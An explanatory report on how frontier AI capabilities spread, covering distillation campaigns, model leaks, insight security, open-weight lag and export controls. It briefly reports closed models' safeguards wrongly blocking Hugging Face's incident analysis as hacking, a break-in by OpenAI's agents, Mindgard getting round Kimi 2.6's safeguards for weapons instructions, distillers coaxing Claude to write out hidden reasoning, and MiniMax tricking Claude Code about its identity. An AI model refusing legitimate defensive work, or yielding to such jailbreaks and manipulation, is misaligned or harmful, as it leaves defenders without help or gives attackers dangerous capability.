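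Even a successful attack recovers very little of a large model. If a model has a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, its last layer contains a billion parameters, or 0.1 per cent of the total. The same algebra does not work on the earlier layers, because they include steps that are not simple multiplication. The attack on OpenAI's models mainly revealed a secret about their size.

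Extraction is a bigger problem for a firm that builds on a public model. The 2024 survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* describes an earlier attack that reconstructed a complete model. The owner had built it on BERT, a public language model, and trained only a new last layer, so the attackers only had to find that layer.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation is routine. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research.

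1. It trains its own base model on a large body of text, or downloads one.
2. It writes thousands or millions of prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, such as finding bugs in a program.
3. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
4. It throws away bad answers, for example programs that fail their tests.
5. It trains its own model, the student, on the remaining answers. As in ordinary training, the aim is to reduce the error in predicting the next token:

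   loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the answer so far)

   which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.
6. It may continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. The teacher can supply the tasks or grade the attempts.

The student usually ends up weaker than the teacher. A developer that distils its own model can train the student to match the teacher's probability for every possible token, but an outsider usually sees only the token the teacher produced. The student also learns only from answers to the questions somebody asked, and a small student may be unable to learn everything in those answers.

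Hiding a model's reasoning also makes distillation harder. Many developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none at all, because the full text is such good training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how distillers tried to get round this by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Such an account may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw that had weakened this kind of protection. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint had found a way to move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

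A student model can match or overtake its teacher where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming, because it learns only from the teacher's correct answers and can improve further by practising. It can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, may be an example. American agencies say that Moonshot distilled data from many models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only the newest American models, including Fable 5. If the agencies are right, K3 overtook its older teachers but not Fable 5.

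### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters). OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and now said it had detected new methods of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

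Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and account data that led to specific researchers |
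| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

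The alleged volumes have since grown. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, and Anthropic's September threat report tied 151 million training queries to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. That is more than nine times the February total for the other three companies combined.

The American government has made similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that organisations, mainly Chinese ones, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build K3.

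The most detailed government document is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory dated 8 September 2026. (CISA is the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity.) It says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

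The agencies list which models each company used but do not publish the evidence behind the lists, and some details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after the first release of R1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, even though its weights are open. These slips don't refute the main charge, but they suggest that someone compiled the lists carelessly.

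None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese firms, and defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The defence of distillation has some force, since Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). But it does not address whether the six companies used false accounts.

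Anthropic's account is the best evidence so far that large campaigns took place. Anthropic gives specific figures, describes how it identified each company, and says that other firms saw some of the same activity. But it competes with those companies and supports export controls on chips, and outsiders cannot examine its logs.

### How much of the rivals' progress comes from distillation

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic says only that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers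 saw no evidence for the claims about K3 and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Neither side has published an estimate of how much distillation contributed, in months of progress or points on a benchmark.

If an average exchange yields 2,000 tokens, the 16 million alleged exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would come to 32 billion tokens, and Alibaba's alleged 151 million queries to about 300 billion. At $15 per million tokens, these would cost about $480,000 and $4.5 million. Distillation on this scale would therefore cost far less than the $78 million reported for training GPT-4, but it would supply only about 0.3 to 3 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens on which a modern base model trains.

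A small amount of text can still matter a lot at the end of training, when the developer teaches a base model to reason, write programs and use tools. Anthropic says its rivals targeted these abilities. But a developer copying another model needs a good base model first, and that takes chips, data and engineers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 0.3 billion tokens, which seems far too little to explain its success, although it may have taken much more from other providers or without being detected.

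The three agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to a larger omission, since DeepSeek itself said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's results at least partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models.

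The evidence about K3 is mixed as well. A screenshot of the model calling itself Claude spread soon after its release, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier proposed upload limits, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's answers would explain this, but the public web also contains a lot of text written by Claude, which a developer can collect by accident. K3's published weights cannot settle the question, because a student model has different weights from its teacher.

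The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and an export order took it offline for 18 days that month. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it must have trained most of the base model before Fable 5 was available. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, which would have helped it in a way distillation could not.

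On this evidence, distillation probably helps Chinese companies catch up quickly when American firms introduce a new ability, but it explains much less about how they build strong base models. A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without answers from American models, and compare the results. The accused companies could run this test but have little reason to publish what they find. Bessent's "never" is too strong, since a company that also trains well by its own methods can overtake the models it learned from.

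### Why distillation is hard to stop

A distiller buys the product the developer sells, and no single request has to look suspicious. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which is modest for a business customer. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs from the September advisory, including use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limit, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks. They also suggest that providers make answers less useful to suspected distillers by limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the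 style, or sending requests to a weaker model without saying so.

Secretly weakening answers can harm honest customers, because most of the accounts a provider suspects may be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 accounts in 100,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so about 92 per cent of the flagged accounts would be honest. The same problem arises whenever distillers are rare. Distillers can also adapt, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already test answer quality to spot such countermeasures.

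Sharing information helps providers deal with accounts that move between them. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. A developer can prevent distillation by outsiders altogether only by keeping the model to itself, which would mean not selling access to it.

### Insights and the people who hold them

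In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published a study of algorithmic insights, which they define as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some insights apply to a model's original training, such as a better architecture or a way to clean data. Others apply to later training, or to running a finished model faster and getting better answers from it.

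A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it does not provide a working model. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a company that took a year's worth of a competitor's methods would get roughly three times as much from the chips it already had. This gain is especially valuable to a company that cannot buy more chips. A thief without chips, data and capable engineers could only sell the insight to a company that had them.

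Some insights are much harder to steal than others. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a useful trick may take only a few sentences to describe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and its size. People at their workshop said that even the core idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An egress limit can't stop the theft of such short descriptions, because even at 1 megabyte a second, 10 kilobytes of text leaves in a hundredth of a second.

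A firm cannot confine insights into how a model is made to a few servers, as it can the model's weights, because staff need the insights for their work and share them in code, slides, chat messages and conversations. A researcher who resigns loses their account and laptop but still knows how the model was made. Some insights also become public through the product. Once a company releases a model that reasons at length before it answers, for example, competitors know that the approach works.

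#### Forty-four ways to lose an insight

The RAND team kept the 38 attack methods from the 2024 study of weights and added six: approaching former employees, drawing information out of people in conversation, spying from outside the building, spying inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The 20 experts they consulted regarded human intelligence (getting secrets from people) as the highest priority, and they included accidental leaks, such as a researcher saying too much at a conference. Employees who copy documents, as in Linwei Ding's case, are therefore only part of the problem.

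The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit weaknesses such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They also worried about firms' own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read a firm's entire codebase may reveal a restricted project to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

These ratings come from fewer people than the 2024 scores did. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the team combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. So a high score seems to reflect agreement that an attack could work more than an estimate of how often it would succeed. The workshop took place in May 2025, before the AI-assisted break-ins of 2026.

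#### Five levels of protection

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five grades of attacker. Each adds further measures to those for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Burden on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private instances for testing models, software that detects intruders | Slight |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Slight |
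| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists and code names, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Rooms shielded against radio and sound, limits on travel and remote work, planted false information to trace leaks | Changes how the whole firm works |
| ISL5 | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment | Severe, with years of preparation and possibly government help |

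Most of the extra protection comes from dividing the firm's knowledge into compartments and letting people see only the parts they need. A spy who gets hired then learns about one area, and a careless employee has less to give away. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which the strictest compartments prevent.

The experts agreed about the first two levels and about the need for compartments. They disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding, and about whether the higher levels justified the loss of productivity. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought the physical measures were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a firm might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at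 ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

That choice would leave the firm's methods exposed to insiders and criminal groups, but ISL4 could drive away the researchers who develop those methods. A researcher who leaves can lawfully use general skill and experience at a competitor, and California, where many of the leading firms are based, does not normally enforce agreements forbidding such moves. No security level can stop another team from discovering the same method independently. The RAND team thinks that some insights give a firm an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain valuable for years.

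## How a GPT-4-class model spreads

Nobody has publicly leaked GPT-4's weights, and no theft of them is known. Yet about 16 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, anyone could download a similarly capable model. The open-weight models of 2026 are far better. A GPT-4-class model, meaning one about as capable as the original GPT-4, can reach new owners by four main routes.

| Route | Who gets the model | How fast | What a recipient needs |
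|---|---|---|---|
| Public leak | Anyone who finds a copy | Hours or days after the first upload | Chips to run it, and no worries about the lack of a licence |
| Secret theft by a state | One government, and anyone it chooses to share with | Days to years of copying | A successful operation, and its own chips |
| Open release | Anyone | The day of release | Chips, or an account with a company that runs the model |
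| Independent training | The new developer, and its customers if it sells access | Months to years | A training cluster, data and skilled staff |

An openly released model is the easiest for recipients to use, because the developer supplies instructions and cloud companies can lawfully run the model for customers who have no suitable chips. A leak circulates the same kind of file, but established companies hesitate to build products on it. Theft by a state reaches the fewest people, though they may be the ones the developer most wanted to keep out.

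The routes also combine. Training a model independently is slow and expensive, but if the developer then publishes the weights, everyone else gets the model immediately.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023).

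The link led to a torrent. BitTorrent, the system behind torrents, splits a file into pieces, and people who download the file also upload pieces to others. No central server holds the file, so there was no single host Meta could ask to delete it. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in about three hours.

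Meta sent takedown requests to websites instead. It wrote to Hugging Face on 6 March, and the site complied. In one of the public notices, *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, osanseviero, asked Meta and the page's owner to discuss the request in public. Two weeks later, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to act against a program called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the program and all its copies, a network of 403 repositories (project folders).

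However, the program downloaded the weights from elsewhere rather than containing them, so removing it only made LLaMA a little harder for a beginner to find. In June, two senators still described the model as available to anyone, anywhere in the world. The requests probably did more to discourage companies from using the leaked copy than to stop individuals from getting it.

### What people built from LLaMA

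On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. By 14 March it could produce one token a second on an older Pixel 5 phone, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. The smallest LLaMA model has about 7 billion parameters, which take up only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

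The original LLaMA models continued a text and did not reliably follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) changed that cheaply in *Alpaca*, a project at Stanford University. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, a small case of distillation. The examples cost less than $500. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the project, reported that the training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In an informal preliminary test judged by the five student authors, the resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models.

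As academics, the Stanford team could apply for an approved copy, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. But the leak let people without Meta's approval repeat the recipe. More than 2,400 GitHub users copied the Alpaca code. One spin-off, Alpaca-LoRA, could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that sold for $55 with 4 gigabytes of memory, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. People can share the add-on without sharing Meta's weights, and anyone who already has LLaMA can attach it.

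Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked on Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". The $600 project therefore shows how little a person has to add once somebody else has paid for a capable base model and lost control of it, but it is weak evidence of what building such a model from scratch would cost. Stanford soon closed its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but this didn't affect the copies other people were running.

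The senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, complained to Meta in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023). They wrote that LLaMA would draft a message from someone pretending to be a person's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT refused. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers. The letter contains little evidence of harm, though only three months had passed since the leak. The actual uses of LLaMA it cites are automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the Alpaca demonstration.

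Despite the letter, Meta released Llama 2 six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, with weights that anyone could download and use for many commercial purposes. This gave people who had waited for a lawful copy a better model than the one leaked four and a half months earlier.

### The Mistral leak

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best open model from the French company Mistral, in most early community tests, and in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

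Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the upload was a copy of an old Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, but Mensch did not say whether that helped identify the employee. Mistral seems not to have tried to remove the model. Mensch appears to have left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution".

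The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Within days somebody had posted an unquantised version. Converting the weights back cannot restore the lost precision, but it makes the model easier to train further, and people were soon discussing improved versions. A developer that hands out only a compressed copy therefore withholds some precision but hardly limits what recipients can do with the model.

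Mistral had built the model by further training Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, and then lost control of it. As with LLaMA, the developer had already given outsiders the whole file, so a monitored data centre and two-person approval would not have protected it. Mistral could have kept control by having early customers query the model on its own servers, an alternative the senators had raised with Meta.

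### The hardware needed to run a copy

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but a reasonable stand-in is DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight processors, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the model fits in one machine and leaves about 457 gigabytes for calculations and users' conversations.

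The same arithmetic gives the minimum hardware for other models.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi K3) | 4 | 1,400 GB | Two eight-processor servers |
| 1.8 trillion (a common guess for GPT-4) | 8 | 1,800 GB | Two eight-processor servers |
| 1.8 trillion | 4 | 900 GB | One eight-processor server |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek V3) | 8 | 671 GB | One eight-processor server |
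| 671 billion | 4 | 336 GB | Half of such a server |
| 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | One 80-gigabyte processor |
| 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB | A phone or very small computer |

Renting is enough for most purposes. Prices vary with the provider, the contract and the shortage of chips, so these estimates are rough. In 2023, Stanford paid under $100 for three hours on eight older GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or at most about $4 per GPU-hour. Assuming a 141-gigabyte GPU also costs $4 an hour, the eight-GPU server would cost $32 an hour, about $770 a day or $280,000 a year. At that price, RAND's OC2 attacker, a lone professional with $10,000, could run the model for about 13 days.

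At the same price, running a thousand servers day and night would cost a state about $280 million a year, and it might struggle to find that many chips. Chips therefore limit how much a recipient can use a GPT-4-class model, but they no longer prevent anyone with modest funds from using one.

Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Going from 8 bits per weight to 4 halves the memory and usually reduces quality only slightly, but heavier compression does more damage, as the tests on stolen weights found. Smaller successors have reduced hardware needs more than compression has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Someone who wants GPT-4's abilities can therefore run a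 newer, smaller model instead of a compressed copy of GPT-4.

The hardware needed to run a model of a fixed level of ability falls each year, but the best open model available may need more hardware than its predecessors did. Kimi K3, for example, is too large for a single eight-processor server even at 4 bits per parameter.

### How GPT-4's abilities became ordinary

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, customers could use it only through the company's servers. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) explained why it kept the weights of its flagship models private. It first sold access to GPT-3 in 2020, partly to pay for its research and partly because it could change or withdraw access if people found harmful uses. It later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The hackers could have continued undetected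 if they had run the models on their own machines.

OpenAI expected the protection to be temporary. In the same comment, it predicted that the capabilities of then-current frontier models would "eventually proliferate widely" because methods were improving and spreading, and computing power was becoming easier to get.

That happened within months. Some open models had already approached GPT-4 on individual tests, as the leaked Mistral model did in January 2024. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and described it as competitive with GPT-4 across a range of tasks. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Meta thus matched GPT-4 by using an amount of computing power that only a few companies could afford, and then released the model's weights for free.

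By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale, with over 10²⁵ operations each. They came from many developers, some of whom keep their weights closed. The count leaves out smaller models that are just as capable, which had become common by then.

In August 2025, OpenAI itself published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters. Epoch AI scores it at about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Training gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of GPT-4's total. Distillation may account for some of the reduction in training compute for models like this.

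If the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has kept halving every eight months, a GPT-4-class model in late 2026 needs

2^(44 ÷ 8) ≈ 45

times less than GPT-4 did 44 months earlier. GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million would shrink to about $1.7 million, even if chips had not become any better value. The figure covers only the computing for a successful run. A developer would still have to pay for data, failed experiments and people who know the methods. It does suggest that independent training at this level is now within reach of a university or a medium-sized company, though few would bother when they can download a better model for nothing.

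The price of using the capability fell faster still. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4. Sixteen months later, in July 2024, it charged 60 cents, a hundredth as much, for GPT-4o mini, a small closed model. Users of a public comparison site preferred GPT-4o mini to GPT-4, although GPT-4 remained better at some tasks.

The spread of GPT-4-class models can be explained without theft, though a secret theft of GPT-4 might have happened. Google, Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese companies had their own chips, data and staff, and they knew from GPT-4's release that its level of capability was attainable. Perfect security around GPT-4's weights would not have stopped them from building their own models.

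### How far open models lag today

Open-weight models took well over a year to match GPT-4, but the lag is shorter for newer models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

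A lag of four months means an open model scores about as well as the best closed model did four months before. The ECI averages many kinds of test, so an open model may have caught up in mathematics and still be well behind in something else. The May figure predates Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

The lag in computer hacking seems to be longer. A July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the tests covered specific hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks, and that AISI warned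 defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

In October 2026, Epoch AI made its own estimate of the gap in hacking ability, putting it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two results come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened over the summer. Kimi K3's hacking results give reason to doubt claims that open models have caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found that K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models on hacking, despite its strong results on other benchmarks.

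All these estimates could be too short, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch's four months could then be closer to eight. But private benchmarks may make open models look worse than they are, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through third-party companies, some of which may run them badly.

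Standard tests may also not reflect how people use the models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, puts the gap on the ECI at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It points out that such measures test every model with a simple set of tools, but developers train their models to work with particular software, such as Claude Code.

The lag also depends on what followers can take from the leaders. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's computing power alone would put its companies about 13 months behind, twice the observed gap, and attributes much of the difference to distillation. An outsider who only wants to use a model can wait for somebody else to catch up and publish one, then download it the same day.

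### The dispute over open release

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix flaws. They also said defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Many signatories also have a commercial interest, since open models create demand for chips and cloud services.

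Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Anthropic also has a financial interest, because it sells access to closed models and competes with free ones.

Each side can cite incidents from the same year. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking and blocked it. It used open models instead. On the other side, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but not yet sent them to users. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers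 had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

The Hugging Face case is a good argument for giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, which the developer of a closed model can do without publishing the weights. But a small company in a poor country may never be accepted as a trusted customer, and it needs protection too. The letter is most persuasive for abilities that attackers already have, and much weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous ability, because the developer cannot take the weights back if defenders turn out to need more time.

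Users can bypass the safeguards of both open and closed models. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week getting round the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and says it obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. The developer of a closed model can correct such a weakness for every user at once, while anyone with an open model can keep the old version. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI concluded from this that a developer should test an open model as a malicious user might modify it, including by further training, before deciding to release it.

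### Export controls and China's new caution

Governments have done more to control closed models than open ones. The abandoned American export rule of January 2025 exempted open weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic concerned two closed models and covered access by any foreign person, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer cannot switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

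Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is before publication, when a government could require a licence to release the weights of a model above some level of ability, although it would have to choose that level in advance and update it as models improve. It could also restrict the chips and rented servers that the largest models need, but that would do little about a model that fits on one processor.

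An American restriction on publishing would have limited effect by itself, because most of the best open models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores about 11 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. China's policy therefore has more effect on which models the public can download, and that policy began to change in late 2026.

In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that it considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that companies were already adjusting. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, respectively, before release. Z.AI had taken a milder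 step in August, warning organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

Leaving hacking material out of a model's training is more robust than teaching the model to refuse, because the model has less ability for a user to unlock. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called it "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. A skilled user could try to train the missing ability back in, and a model that is good at ordinary programming already has much of the knowledge that hacking requires.

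Commercial motives may also matter, since Chinese developers earn little from models they give away and could charge for their best ones if they stopped publishing them. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards strong hacking abilities as a strategic asset. On that view, the new policy would keep the most capable models away from foreign criminals while leaving them available to the Chinese state.

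If the proposal becomes law and Alibaba's choice becomes the norm, the lag between closed and open models will probably grow, because few American companies publish models near the frontier. The lag between American and Chinese developers would not necessarily change. The policy also would not affect GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or the many GPT-4-class models that people have already downloaded.

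## Whether security prevents proliferation or buys time

Two premises in the case for guarding weights are still disputed. Premise 4 is that firms can protect weights adequately at a bearable cost. Premise 5 is that other routes to the same capability are slow enough for this protection to change who has the capability and when.

### Can a firm keep its weights from a determined state?

People who disagree about this often have different standards of success. In the comments on the forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, one participant wanted an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. A sceptic who had worked in formal security replied that state-proof security is "not a thing", and thought it unreasonable to expect to keep a file in daily use from being stolen by such an operation for two years.

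The sceptic doubted firms as much as technology. Isolating the servers and replacing untrusted suppliers might help, but in the sceptic's experience managers refuse such measures. The sceptic thought a firm that agreed would almost have to stop work, and would let someone less careful take the lead. The sceptic preferred to plan for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that firms would do this either, because they would have to admit that their protection will probably fail.

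In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues that security should make stealing a firm's best weights cost much more than recreating the model. He does not want every model locked down, and he thinks protecting most of a firm's methods would be too costly. He is optimistic about protecting weights because they are a huge file that almost nobody needs to read directly, so a firm can restrict access to narrow interfaces, require more than one person to approve access, and limit outgoing data.

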